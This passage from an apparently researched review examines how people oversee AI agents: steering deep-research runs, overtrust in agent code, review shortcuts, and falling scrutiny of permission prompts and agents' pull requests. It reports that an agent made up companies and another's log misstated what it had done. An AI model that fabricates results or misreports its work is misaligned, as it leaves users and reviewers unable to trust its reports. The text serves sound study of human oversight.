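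One participant said that seeing the steps for writing search queries and finding papers gave them "more faith" that they were covering the field well. They may have been right, but the researchers didn't compare the papers with an independent list, and a sensible-looking series of searches can miss a whole line of work that uses different terminology.

### Inspecting and redirecting a run

In *InterDeepResearch*, Pan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked eight frequent users to run a deep-research tool of their choice and say aloud when they would like to step in. All eight wanted to steer the agent in real time. One described noticing that the research was going in the wrong direction and having to "watch helplessly". Another sometimes wanted the agent to stop digging into details and look more widely, or to drop everything else and follow up a promising discovery. An initial plan couldn't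 have included that last instruction, because it depended on what the agent found along the way.

Participants also had trouble following what the agent was doing. A display might show that it was searching or reading a page, but not what it was looking for or how the step would help answer the question. Without that information, users can't tell whether an unexpected step is useful or a mistake.

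InterDeepResearch shows the agent's run as a chat, as a diagram of which steps depend on which, and as cards with the information each step produced. Users can stop the agent at any time and tell it what to do differently. They can also select a sentence and have a second agent trace it back through the earlier steps to the original source.

Fifteen frequent users tried the system on a task from a list, such as finding video games whose gameplay centers on AI, and then on a question of their own. They relied most on the diagram, which they rated 4.6 out of 5, and several hardly looked at the chat view. They traced claims when the information was important or a conclusion surprised them. One participant, who was collecting job openings, refined the agent's search strategy over several rounds. He then traced an interesting listing to a small study-abroad forum he would never have thought of,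 and found more openings there.

He discovered a gap in the search by accident, because one result came from a place the agent hadn't searched thoroughly. In Pan and colleagues' own demonstration, a fictional recruiter uses a more reliable method. She wants to find all the Chinese founders in one intake of a start-up programme. After a few minutes, the agent has found five by searching unsystematically. She stops it and tells it to get a complete list of the companies first, then go through them one by one. Later she sees several "page not found" errors, compares the names with the list, and discovers that the agent has made up some of the companies.

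The list partly serves as a test suite, because she can use it to count the companies the agent hasn't checked. Many questions have no such list. Our user could get a list of the four countries' official subsidy schemes, but not a list of every study that has evaluated them.

The 15 participants, four of whom had experience building deep-research systems, gave InterDeepResearch 4.4 out of 5 for steering. The study included no second system, so they could compare it only with their memories of other tools. The researchers don't report how often people interrupted the agent or how many of their corrections worked. One participant felt confident that the final report was truthful because trust had built up during the collaboration, but nobody checked the reports for errors.

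Other researchers have built similar controls without studying how people use them. *ResearStudio* (Yang and Weng, 2025) lets the user pause the agent and edit the plan or the code during a run. Yang and Weng tested the system on a benchmark in its fully autonomous mode, so their results show that it can perform well with the controls added, but not whether the controls help users.

### What happens to the user's details

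Many people start a research task and leave. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens During Autonomous Deep Research After the User Steps Away?*, tested whether the details such users give about themselves still affect the agent's work later on. Without human participants, they gave agents from five model families a task and a description of the user, then ran the same task with one fact about the user changed. In one pair, a student wants a plan for two weeks of backpacking in South-East Asia, and the descriptions differ only in whether the student is male or female.

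A language model then read the agent's search requests and final recommendations, without being told which version the agent had received, and judged which of the two users they suited. The researchers converted these judgments into a score of 1 if each user got something that suited them and not the other, 0 if there was no difference, and −1 if each got something that suited the other instead. On average, the search requests scored 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.24) and the final recommendations 0.83 (0.72 to 0.92).

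The user's details evidently still had an effect at the end. But the gap between the scores makes their effect on the search look smaller than it was, because the researchers calculated the two scores differently. They averaged the search score over all the requests in a run, whereas a report needed only one main recommendation that suited the user and none that suited the other user. Suppose one request in six reflects the user's sex and the other five concern train times and visas, which both students need. The searches then score about 0.17, even if the agent looked up everything that the detail called for. Liu, Zhang and colleagues themselves warn that the scores don't share a scale.

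Other results don't depend on this comparison. In an exploratory part of the study, the agents looked into the same broad subquestion for both users in 363 of 390 cases. The main difference between users was how many of the searches went to each subquestion. In the main study, 28 pairs had no overall difference in searches and had recommendations clear enough to judge. In 27 of these pairs, the recommendations still suited the right users. It seems that agents often do much the same research for everyone and adapt the advice to the user when they write it up.

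This may be fine for the backpackers. But Sridhar and Selvan point out that a banker investigating a company needs detailed financial data, whereas a general reader wants to know what the company does. If the agent collects only general information, its report may lack the figures even if it is addressed to a banker. A user reading the plan should therefore look for at least one step that the agent would not have included for somebody else.

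Timing also matters, because a user who waits for a draft before objecting will usually be too late to influence the searches, unless she asks for more of them. In 84 of the 86 runs in which the agent searched for information and saved a draft, it produced the first draft only after its last search. Drafts also tended to keep their direction when the agent rewrote them. Of 41 rewritten drafts that had suited the right user, 39 led to final reports that still did, although many of the rewrites were extensive.

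The measure is coarse because a recommendation can suit the user in general and still leave out a condition she cares about or get a fact wrong. The judging model often didn't reach a clear answer, and in the small human check that the researchers preserved, the two main reviewers agreed on eight of 13 items. The agents in the main study ran at their lowest reasoning settings, and many runs were short. The study doesn't test what happens to a detail that the user adds while editing the plan or during a run.

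### Three months of use

In *Working Through Representation*, Chen, Ling and colleagues (2026) followed seven experienced agent users for three months as they used MalleableSpace, a large canvas for notes, papers, web pages and agents. The participants had backgrounds in software, product management and research, and used the canvas for literature reviews, presentations, coding and other work of their own choosing. It served some of the purposes of a research plan, such as recording open questions and giving agents directions.

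Some participants put off deciding on a structure. One began with a tree of topics, found that it "constrains my exploration", and left the material in loose piles. Once a clearer structure emerged, the participant explained it to an agent, which rearranged everything. The same person marked undecided questions in a bright colour to discuss with an agent later. Most of the plans described so far list only what the agent will do, so they have no place for questions the user wants to leave open.

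When an agent proposed a structure, participants treated it as a suggestion. One asked an agent to group interview findings by theme, thought the groups were too loose, and worked with the agent to reduce them to three. This participant also had two agents write alternative plans for the same problem and put both on the canvas to compare them. A user who sees two plans side by side may notice a choice she would have missed in either one alone.

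The participants also had to move a lot of information between programs. In the first weeks, one had to re-upload papers that were already in Zotero, a reference manager, and another had to copy conclusions from the canvas to a coding agent. From the fourth week, participants could connect their own agents, and the researchers then gradually gave these agents more access to the canvas, which removed some of the copying. One practical reason people give a research agent too little context is that the relevant paper or decision may be in a program the agent can't open.

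To protect participants' privacy, the researchers analysed only the examples people chose to share, along with the group discussions and interviews. People are more likely to share a canvas that worked than one they gave up on, so the study is better evidence of what practices are possible than of how often they succeed.

### Thinner evidence than for coding

None of the user studies of research plans described here has more than 16 participants, and most participants were computer scientists or already used such tools often. There is little evidence on analysts, historians or office workers. Studies of coding agents, by contrast, can draw on tens of thousands of recorded sessions, in which researchers can count interruptions, complaints and lines of code that were kept. The experiments on everyday tasks and data analysis described earlier included a wider range of people, but those tasks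 had a correct result that the researchers could check.

Some related studies are about trust rather than plans. In *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools* (2026), 15 researchers thought aloud while they used AI in the early stages of a project. Eleven of them had to keep checking the output to re-establish their trust. These checks are sensible, but they don't show what a report has left out.

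The biggest gap is that none of these studies measured whether editing a research plan produces a more complete or accurate report. To test completeness, researchers could use questions for which experts have already compiled the relevant studies, as medical reviewers do. They could let half the participants edit the plan, then count how many of those studies each report misses.

### One vague question

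Suppose our user works for a city that wants landlords to replace the gas boilers in rented flats. She asks, "How well do heat-pump subsidies work?" The agent proposes this plan:

1. Find the main subsidy schemes in Europe since 2020.
2. Compare the number of installations before and after each scheme began.
3. Estimate how much homeowners save on heating after they switch.
4. Summarise the main criticisms.

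Step 3 covers what homeowners save, which would be reasonable for most people who ask this question but is little use to her in judging whether landlords will install a heat pump. In a rented flat, the landlord usually pays for the heat pump and the tenant gets the lower bill. She would rather know how many landlords applied for the subsidy and whether they raised the rent afterwards.

She could have prevented the problem by mentioning rented flats at the start. The agent might also have prevented it by asking who was supposed to install the heat pumps. If it had instead asked which countries to include, she would have answered and still got step 3.

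With some invented but plausible times for a 20-minute run, this is what it costs her to catch the problem at each point:

| When she catches it | What she does | Her extra time | Extra waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the run | Reads the plan and rewrites step 3 | 3 minutes | None |
| During the run | Looks at the progress display, sees savings calculators for homeowners and redirects the agent | 4 minutes | 5 minutes |
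| After the run | Asks for more research, then rereads the changed sections and the conclusions | 17 minutes | 10 minutes |

If reading the plan takes two of the three minutes, she spends them on every plan, including the good ones. Each time she finds a step like this, she spends one more minute fixing it and saves 17 minutes later. Reading therefore saves time overall if she finds such a step in more than about one plan in eight, assuming she would otherwise have caught it in the report.

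She might not catch it there, because the section on savings would be accurate and properly sourced, and the conclusion that subsidies work well would follow from it. If she passed that conclusion on, the city could spend a year's budget on grants that few landlords take up.

An unnecessary step usually does less harm than a misdirected one. If step 3 had been a history of the heat pump, she could have skipped that section or had the agent delete it, although writing it would have used time in which the agent might have searched for something she needed.

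Some changes can't be made before the run. Suppose the plan is about landlords from the start, and halfway through, the agent finds that one country lets landlords pass part of the cost on to tenants. That may matter more to the city than the size of any grant. If she is watching and the tool allows it, she can redirect the remaining searches to rent rules. Otherwise she reads about it in a single paragraph of the finished report and has to decide whether it is worth another run.

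## Relying on plans and code one has not understood

The city employee who passes on the agent's conclusion about heat pumps is relying on the agent, whether or not she trusts it. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that the agent will do what she needs even though she can't be sure it will. Reliance is behaviour, such as using the report, merging the code or letting the plan run. Either can occur without the other. A developer who doubts an agent may still merge its code because she has no time to write her own, while a colleague who thinks highly of the same agent may reread every line because the code calculates salaries.

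Overtrust means relying on an agent when neither its record nor the user's own checks justify doing so. Most researchers call this overreliance, and some define it more narrowly. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on decisions with AI advice, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Such cases are easier to count than unjustified reliance, but the two definitions can classify the same case differently. A developer who merges a thousand unread lines from an unreliable agent has overtrusted it even if the code is correct. If another developer tests the code thoroughly but misses a fault that appears only in leap years, they have accepted bad code without overtrusting the agent.

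### What would show overtrust

A trust questionnaire measures people's attitude towards an agent, but not whether the agent deserves their trust or whether they act on it. An approval rate measures behaviour, but as the HULA figures showed, it can be high because the plans are good or because people check them poorly. It may also be high because people would have chosen the same thing themselves. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites research in which people who agreed with an AI's conclusion examined its reasoning less, so approval is probably least informative when a plan proposes what the user already expected.

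To establish overtrust, researchers need to know whether each output was correct, whether the person accepted it, what they checked before deciding, and how serious a mistake would have been. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people made their decision in several steps, which lets researchers compare a person's answer before and after the advice. This works for short questions, but a developer can't reasonably be asked to write all the code before seeing the agent's version. For agents, it is more practical to plant errors in the output.

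In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied 36 people who knew at least basic Python. Each used a coding agent for six short tasks. In two, the agent's code was correct. In another two, it failed the automatic checks that participants had to run, and a comment named the problem. In the remaining two, it passed the checks but contained a silent defect. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

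Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they left the defect in place, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. Participants who caught one silent defect and missed the other mostly reported checking more thoroughly on the one they caught.

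Participants went beyond the compulsory checks in 65 of the 71 cases, but in 23 of those the extra check was generic, such as asking the agent to "check" its work. In one task the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing cancelled charges might not expose this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. In five cases participants produced evidence that exposed the defect but didn't realise what it meant.

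The overall rate depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted, since participants fixed 75% of one kind and 8% of another. Some may also have checked little because nothing was at stake, as one participant said, and that isn't necessarily overtrust. The confidence ratings are harder to explain this way, because someone who skips a check that doesn't matter can still say she isn't sure the code is right.

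### Four shortcuts

The developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues used four rules of thumb to review an agent's work without reading all of it. Each is sound under some conditions.

Many participants treated the plan as a substitute for the work. One read the plan, objected to anything disagreeable, and didn't care what the agent "does in between". Checking only the plan works if the agent follows it and it settles everything that matters. This failed in the *Waypoint* experiment when the agent created the data layer promised in the plan but routed only one of 83 places through it. It also fails when the agent follows a bad plan, such as the plausible one that most people trusted in the currency task.

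They also took passing tests as proof of correct code. One participant argued that if people took full responsibility for the tests, nobody would need to look at the code at all. How much a pass is worth depends on the tests. If correct code always passes, then

chance that passing code is wrong = (w × m) / (w × m + 1 − w)

where w is the share of the agent's code that is wrong and m is the chance that wrong code passes. Suppose that one feature in five is wrong. With tests that catch 90% of the faulty ones, a feature that passes has a 2.4% chance of being wrong. With tests that never touch the requirement the agent got wrong, the chance is still 20%, and the developer sees the same green tick. An agent that writes its own tests can easily push m up. If it has misunderstood how refunds work, its test will probably contain the same misunderstanding.

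A third habit was to skim the agent's output, explanations or summary of changes. One developer read only the names and inputs of the functions and asked about any that seemed unnecessary. Another had the agent draw a diagram of how data moved through a large pull request, to check whether the main parts were there and properly connected. Skimming is enough when the likely mistakes can be seen without close reading and the reader knows what should be there.

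Reading an agent's log isn't enough when a wrong detail looks like a right one. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, checked the results of the Magentic-UI sessions described earlier. One participant, who had added garlic puffs and fries to a pizza order, read in the log that the agent had put three items in the cart and believed it, but there were only two. In six of the 12 aquarium tasks, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it, and only three of those six participants noticed.

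Finally, developers deferred to the agent when they were working with unfamiliar languages or libraries. One said of an unknown library, "I never used it, so yes you are right!" Another, who hadn't known the programming language Go a month earlier, shipped a feature in it after reading every line and finding that they "looked legit". Deference makes sense when the agent is more likely to be right than the user, and when either a mistake would do little harm or something other than the user's impression will reveal it. But the less someone knows, the less her own reading adds as a check. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, the six beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and the seven advanced programmers 57%, yet the less experienced participants weren't correspondingly less confident. One participant accepted the code despite understanding only the expected output and not the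 whole implementation.

One developer gave the same prompt to two different agents and felt safer when they agreed. Comparing answers helps catch errors if the agents tend to make different mistakes, but not if they make the same one. For example, two research agents that both take a subsidy amount from last year's page will agree on the wrong amount.

### Finishing the task and understanding the code

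People defer to an agent partly because they often get a better result with it than they would alone. Chen and colleagues measured this by giving 20 students one task with Copilot and a similar one with the agent OpenHands. All the students used Copilot regularly, and most had at least three years of professional programming experience. Their tasks were to find and analyse data from the web, add a feature to an existing project, or fix a bug in one. The researchers picked problems that agents had failed to solve alone.

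A quarter of the students solved their task with Copilot, and 60% did with the agent, OpenHands. Those who succeeded spent an average of 25.1 minutes with Copilot and 12.5 with the agent, not counting the time the agent was working. Including that time, the average with the agent was 27.9 minutes, so it saved the students effort but they didn't finish sooner. The averages cover only about five successes with Copilot and 12 with the agent. Nobody solved the data problems with Copilot, so the averages also partly compare different tasks.

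The students also found the agent less mentally taxing, but 55% said they understood Copilot's output better. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). One student said that with Copilot "it's the bad code and errors that helps me understand". Another had to ask the agent whether it had deleted most of the functions in a file, and why. But Chen and colleagues asked students how well they understood the code and didn't test them, so the study can't show whether students actually understood less with the agent.

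Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, did test this. They had 54 computer science students build a web version of a game like noughts and crosses. About half, chosen at random, worked with an agent that edited their code. The others had a chatbot that gave only general snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Afterwards everyone answered up to 12 unannounced questions about their own code, then had 20 minutes to extend it without the agent.

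The students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements, but they scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on the comprehension questions. They did slightly better at extending the code, but worse once the researchers adjusted for the better code they had started with. Among students who used the agent, novices handed in code as good as the experts' but understood it less well, so a teacher or manager who sees only the finished code can't tell the two groups apart. Pasting in the task description and auto-accepting edits were both associated with lower comprehension, though this may be because students who cared less about the code did both. Most students still preferred agents.

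The loss was smaller when people used a chatbot to write short Java methods. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026), 35 students, academics and developers wrote one method alone and another with the chatbot, then looked for errors the researchers had planted in both. On average, participants found 11% more errors in the code they had written themselves, and finished 20% faster. Comprehension dropped significantly among those who relied heavily on the chatbot and engaged little with the task. This suggests that people can still understand generated code they use if they work with it instead of just passing it on.

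In *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025), one participant's code passed all 13 tests, but the participant scored 5 out of 13 on comprehension. This gap may not matter for a throwaway prototype, but it does for software that others build on. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar et al. read and approved every line because coworkers would make decisions that depended on the developer knowing exactly how the code worked.

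### Feeling that one understands

People might still manage their ignorance well if they knew about it. *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) compared how well people thought they understood something with how well they did on a test. The 85 participants, aged 19 to 27 and mostly students, each used one of four randomly assigned versions of a chatbot to learn an academic concept and to solve a puzzle about weighing coins. After each task, they rated their understanding from 1 to 5 and answered an open question, which a researcher graded.

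The last two columns show how much higher each group scored than the group with the standard chatbot, in standard deviations:

| Version | What the chatbot did | Concept | Puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Gave a full answer at once | | |
| Explaining back | Asked users to restate the answer in their own words | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Contrast | Offered counterarguments and plausible wrong alternatives | 0.32 | 0.74 |
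| Hints | Led users through the steps before giving a solution | 0.56 | 1.14 |

After learning the concept, users of the standard chatbot rated their understanding at 4.65 out of 5 on average and scored 1.90 out of 3. Users who had to explain the concept back rated their understanding lower, at 4.32, but scored higher, at 2.36. On the puzzle, users of the standard chatbot scored 1.40 out of 4. Trust in the chatbot barely differed between the four groups, so a trust questionnaire alone would not have revealed these results.

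Only the 1.14 for hints on the puzzle is statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The standard chatbot also gave longer answers and lacked the summary and quiz buttons that the other versions had, so the questions and hints may not explain the whole difference. The rating and the test use different scales, so a rating of 4.65 out of 5 doesn't by itself prove overconfidence. A student may also have understood what she read and still been unable to answer the question.

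Still, the finding fits others in which people's impressions did not match their results. METR's developers believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, and *Waypoint*'s users became more willing to let the agent proceed but did not score better on a quiz.

### Is it reasonable to take shortcuts?

Dhanorkar and colleagues defend the developers' rules of thumb as "not lazy shortcuts but necessary adaptations" by people who have too little time and information to check everything, and so settle for a review that is good enough. Economists and psychologists call this bounded rationality. A developer who reads every line and follows every step gives up much of what she gained by delegating. One participant tried to watch and criticise each of the agent's steps, found this impossible at speed, and switched to detailed specifications.

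At first, one researcher saw the rules as risky shortcuts and another saw them as ways of coping. They resolved this by going back to the interviews to see why developers used the rules. But developers can have good reasons for using a rule that is unreliable. The researchers didn't determine which of the four rules are worth keeping, and they couldn't have done so from the interviews because they didn't check the participants' code.

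The main objection is that users can't tell when a shortcut has stopped working. Suppose a developer merges 100 changes because they pass the tests, and five are faulty. One crashes, and the other four produce slightly wrong totals that nobody checks. She thinks the shortcut has failed once, when it has failed five times. If a new kind of task brings in ten more silent faults, she will still know of only one failure.

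Users can miss even failures that stop an agent altogether. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), 14 of 31 users ran into at least one operational error. When OpenAI's browser agent Operator got stuck, it generally froze without an error message, and many users didn't realise it had failed. They blamed the website, their computer's security settings or themselves.

Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed regular AI users, some of whom knew when they were being careless. One said the problem was discipline rather than awareness. Another said that when busy, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly." The carelessness is defensible for the first person, who has weighed the time against the risk, but not for the second.

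It also works better for people who find out how their shortcuts turn out. After the first three tasks, participants in the experiment saw which of their solutions had been wrong. They fixed 28% of the silent defects before that and 51% afterwards, mostly because they recognised more of the defects, since they did not check more often. Practice may explain part of the gain. Their average confidence hardly changed, from 4.17 to 4.09.

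A developer could get similar feedback by choosing some merged changes at random and reading them in full. If she finds no faults in 20 changes, she can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 14%. To be as confident that it is below 3%, she would need to find none in about 100. Both figures assume that she spots every fault in the changes she reads.

### What has been tried against overtrust

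One remedy is to show the user what the agent assumed and where its information came from. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had 12 people judge finished answers from web tasks with three kinds of summary. When the answer was wrong, people recognized this 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's actions, 52% with a text linked to its sources, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. Each summary came with different tasks, so the ranking is tentative. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's steps seemed reasonable or logical. Others pointed to the evidence shown, as if it must support the answer because it was there.

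The researchers built the checklist into a fuller interface, with links to the matching passages and screenshots, and tested it against an ordinary log with 12 new participants. Participants judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the new interface and 35 with the log. They also caught errors faster with the new interface, in an average of 230 seconds compared with 271. But when they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident in it, at 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6. The checklist put a green tick beside each requirement the agent assessed as met, even when that assessment was wrong. Waypoint's list partly avoids this problem because it can show when only the agent's own claim supports an assumption.

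Warnings have a similar weakness. *MUSE* (2026) tested a tool that warns people about possible mistakes by data-analysis agents. More than half of the mistakes were unverified assumptions about how the data were organised, yet users paid less attention to warnings about the meaning and structure of the data. They revised the work after two of these warnings and asked about one. The paper counts users' greater confidence in their results as a benefit, but it would be one only if the results had improved too.

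Explanations alone don't reliably stop people from relying too much on AI. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which explanations failed to reduce overreliance and sometimes increased it, perhaps because people trust a system more when it provides explanations. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites work in which explanations that were easy to understand did reduce overreliance. Both findings make sense if people use an explanation to check an answer only when that is quicker than working the answer out themselves.

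Asking users to do some of the thinking has better support. Cognitive forcing functions are features that make people think before they accept an answer, such as by asking them to decide first or by delaying the AI's recommendation. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* found that these features reduced overreliance but often made the tools less pleasant and harder to use. In the experiment by Eleftheriou and colleagues, hints were the most effective of these features and didn't significantly raise reported workload. For coding, the best comparable evidence comes from Aporia, whose yes-or-no questions left programmers with fewer false beliefs about their own feature. But among the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, seven found that a remedy made reliance more appropriate, five found that it made reliance less appropriate, and six found no clear effect.

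A visible mistake may be the strongest prompt to check an agent's work, but its effect seems to fade quickly. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task that had failed its checks, but only one of 11 when the agent had got one task right in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

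## Review fatigue in approving actions, plans and diffs

One correct answer from the agent gave the participants in that experiment little reason to check less, but a developer who has approved two thousand harmless commands has a much better reason. People who check an agent's work less closely over time may be losing attention, or they may be responding sensibly to its good record. Approvals rise in both cases, so counting them isn't enough to tell which is happening.

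### Three explanations for falling scrutiny

A developer who approves her fortieth permission prompt of the day without reading it may have review fatigue, because she has already read too much, or habituation, because the prompt looks like the 39 before it. She may also have decided, perhaps justifiably, that reading every prompt wastes her time because the agent has asked for nothing harmful in months.

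These explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | Scrutiny falls with | It recovers after | What gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | The amount she has read lately, of any kind | A break or a lighter load | Errors late in the day or deep in a long diff |
| Habituation | The number of similar requests | A request that looks different | Harmful requests that look routine |
| Justified lowering | The agent's record of good work | A mistake, a new kind of task, higher stakes | Mostly rare or cheap errors |

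The last explanation depends heavily on the stakes, as an invented example shows. Reading a command takes a developer ten seconds and catches 80% of the harmful ones. If one command in 2,000 is harmful and would take a working day to fix, reading saves her an average of about 11.5 seconds per command, barely more than the time it takes. If only one in 10,000 is harmful, reading saves 2.3 seconds, and she is right to stop. But if a harmful command could wipe the customer database and take 100 working days to fix, reading saves almost four minutes per command even at the lower rate. A developer who lowers her scrutiny for good reasons will therefore still read any command that could affect that database.

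She will also miss some errors she would have caught before, so a low catch rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Missing an error is harder to excuse when the command could do serious damage and a glance would have shown that.

### Permission prompts

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Its earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. The company suspects that many users approve by reflex. They may, but most prompts concern harmless commands that a careful reader would also approve.

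The 97% also excludes prompts that people have switched off. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users have used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. About half of active users of the command-line version have written rules that let certain shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules permit almost anything, such as any Python program. Some of these users are presumably tired of prompts, while others may work in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a bad command can do little harm.

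To measure whether people would notice a dangerous request, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving the command did not run anything harmful.

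The testers blocked the command 13.6% of the time. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a model decides whether each action may go ahead, and it blocked 89%. The company's figures imply this breakdown:

| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 |

If every command had needed approval from both a person and auto mode, they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053. That is only six more than auto mode stopped alone, so a person who clicks through prompts at this rate adds almost nothing as a second check.

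Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. Fatigue and habituation would both cause this drop, and the test can't separate them because the prompts were numerous and similar. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared. If it didn't, the testers who got past 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start.

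The drop also explains only a small part of the failure. Testers approved roughly 83% of the dangerous commands even early on, before the session could have tired them much. They may already have had the habit from their ordinary work, or they may not have understood the commands. They also had little to lose, because they were working on a project that wasn't theirs, in an environment somebody else had set up. A developer with her own files at risk would probably do better, though the test didn't measure how much.

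The test does help to interpret the 3% of prompts that users reject. If users rejected only dangerous commands, and caught 13.6% of them as the testers did, then about 22% of all prompts would have to be for dangerous commands, which is implausible for an agent people use every day. Most rejections must have other reasons, such as a harmless command that wasn't what the user wanted, so the rejection rate is weak evidence about safety in either direction.

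Anthropic published all of this in August 2026 in a post announcing that auto mode would become the default, so it was arguing for a change to its own product. It also advertised that auto mode lets the agent work for longer and that teams using it ship about 25% more pull requests. The experiment is still worth taking seriously, and it is larger than almost any other in this field. But the company chose the commands and the setting, so it would be useful for an outside group to repeat the test with developers working on their own projects.

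### Careful with code, less careful with actions

Wu and colleagues surveyed developers about how often they approve seven types of agent action without close review. Developers who said they carefully review most or all of the agent's code were not significantly less likely than the others to do this often. Of these 105 developers, 61% often approve at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others.

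"At least one of seven" is a generous measure, and the rates for single types are lower, from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services. So people seem to take some account of risk, as they would if they had deliberately lowered their scrutiny.

Other results fit that explanation less well. Developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve at least one type of action without close review (70% against 43%), and the difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The 65 developers who worked on systems that could cause physical, medical or operational harm approved actions without close review more often than the others for six of the seven action types. Developers who gave agents more freedom also tended to review requests less closely,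 and they didn't make up for it with more safeguards such as restricted access. If people were adjusting their scrutiny to the danger, at least the first two groups should have reviewed more closely than other developers. But the survey didn't ask how reliable each person's agent was, and someone on a hospital software team may have a well-isolated test system that makes most approvals harmless.

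Developers who inspect diffs were more careful about approving four risky types of action, including destructive commands and changes to production settings.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could choose more than one answer, and about 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which the researchers think is an underestimate because people were judging themselves.

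All three explanations appear in the interviews, and one interviewee gave all of them. This person worried about permissions at first, then noticed that the agent kept "asking for similar permissions" and "stopped caring", which sounds like habituation. They also said there was no way to go through all the requests, which is a problem of volume (another interviewee complained of having to click something every ten seconds). And they paid less attention once the agent had performed reliably several times, as did 32% of the survey respondents. So even people describing their own behaviour may not know which cause is responsible.

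Time pressure is another reason people skip review. One developer with three hours to deliver something said, "I'm not going to read anything." This developer may not have been tired or used to the prompts, and might read everything the next day.

In the survey, 77% said they look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% at unexpected requests. This would be a sensible way to save attention, but it works only if people notice such requests, and someone who has stopped reading prompts won't. The testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the clearly dangerous commands. Rising interruptions among experienced Claude Code users suggest that practitioners may also have moved some of their attention from prompts to the agent's work.

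### Repeat reviewers of agents' pull requests

The amount of material is a more obvious problem with diffs. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% of respondents agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with the code agents generate.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied whether the same people reviewed differently over time. They looked at public pull requests that coding agents had submitted to GitHub projects between January and July 2025, and selected the 400 people who had reviewed at least ten of them, for a total of 11,429 reviews. They divided each person's reviews, in order, into ten equal parts, then pooled the first parts across all reviewers, the second parts, and so on.

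| | First tenth | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approve | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that request changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

The average change was smaller than these extremes, with the approval rate rising by about six percentage points between the first and second half of each person's reviews. The rate rose for 52% of reviewers, fell for 28%, and stayed the same for the rest.

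Reviewers approve the pull request in 28% of reviews, and most of the other reviews contain only comments, with no request for changes. One pull request can also get several reviews before somebody approves it, so a low approval rate doesn't necessarily mean that reviewers are strict. The rate would rise if agents' pull requests needed fewer rounds of comments, even if reviewers eventually accepted exactly the same ones.

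Yu and colleagues consider the 22% drop in inline comments (remarks attached to particular lines) their best evidence for habituation. They argue that a reviewer who had merely learned to trust the agent would approve more but inspect just as closely. But someone with good reason to trust an agent also has good reason to inspect its work less. Comments also aren't a separate measure of effort, because reviewers usually have less to say about code they approve. If approving reviews contained no inline comments, the other 72.1% of reviews in the first tenth would average 1.40 comments each. If non-approving reviews still averaged 1.40 in the last tenth, where they make up 57.6% of the total, the overall average would be 0.81, close to the 0.79 the researchers found. Some approving reviews do contain comments, so this calculation overstates the effect, but the rise in approvals could explain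 much of the drop without anyone reading less carefully.

The researchers also collected reviews of 6,618 pull requests that people had written for the same projects, and 728 reviewers had reviewed both people's and agents' code. In January, reviewers approved agents' pull requests less often than people's (30.7% against 37.8%). By June, the approval rate for agents' pull requests was about ten percentage points higher than for people's. General fatigue or growing leniency should have affected reviews of everyone's code, so this change counts against both explanations. Reviewers may instead have become habituated to agents' code in particular, or that code may have improved.

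### The follow-up and the rival explanations

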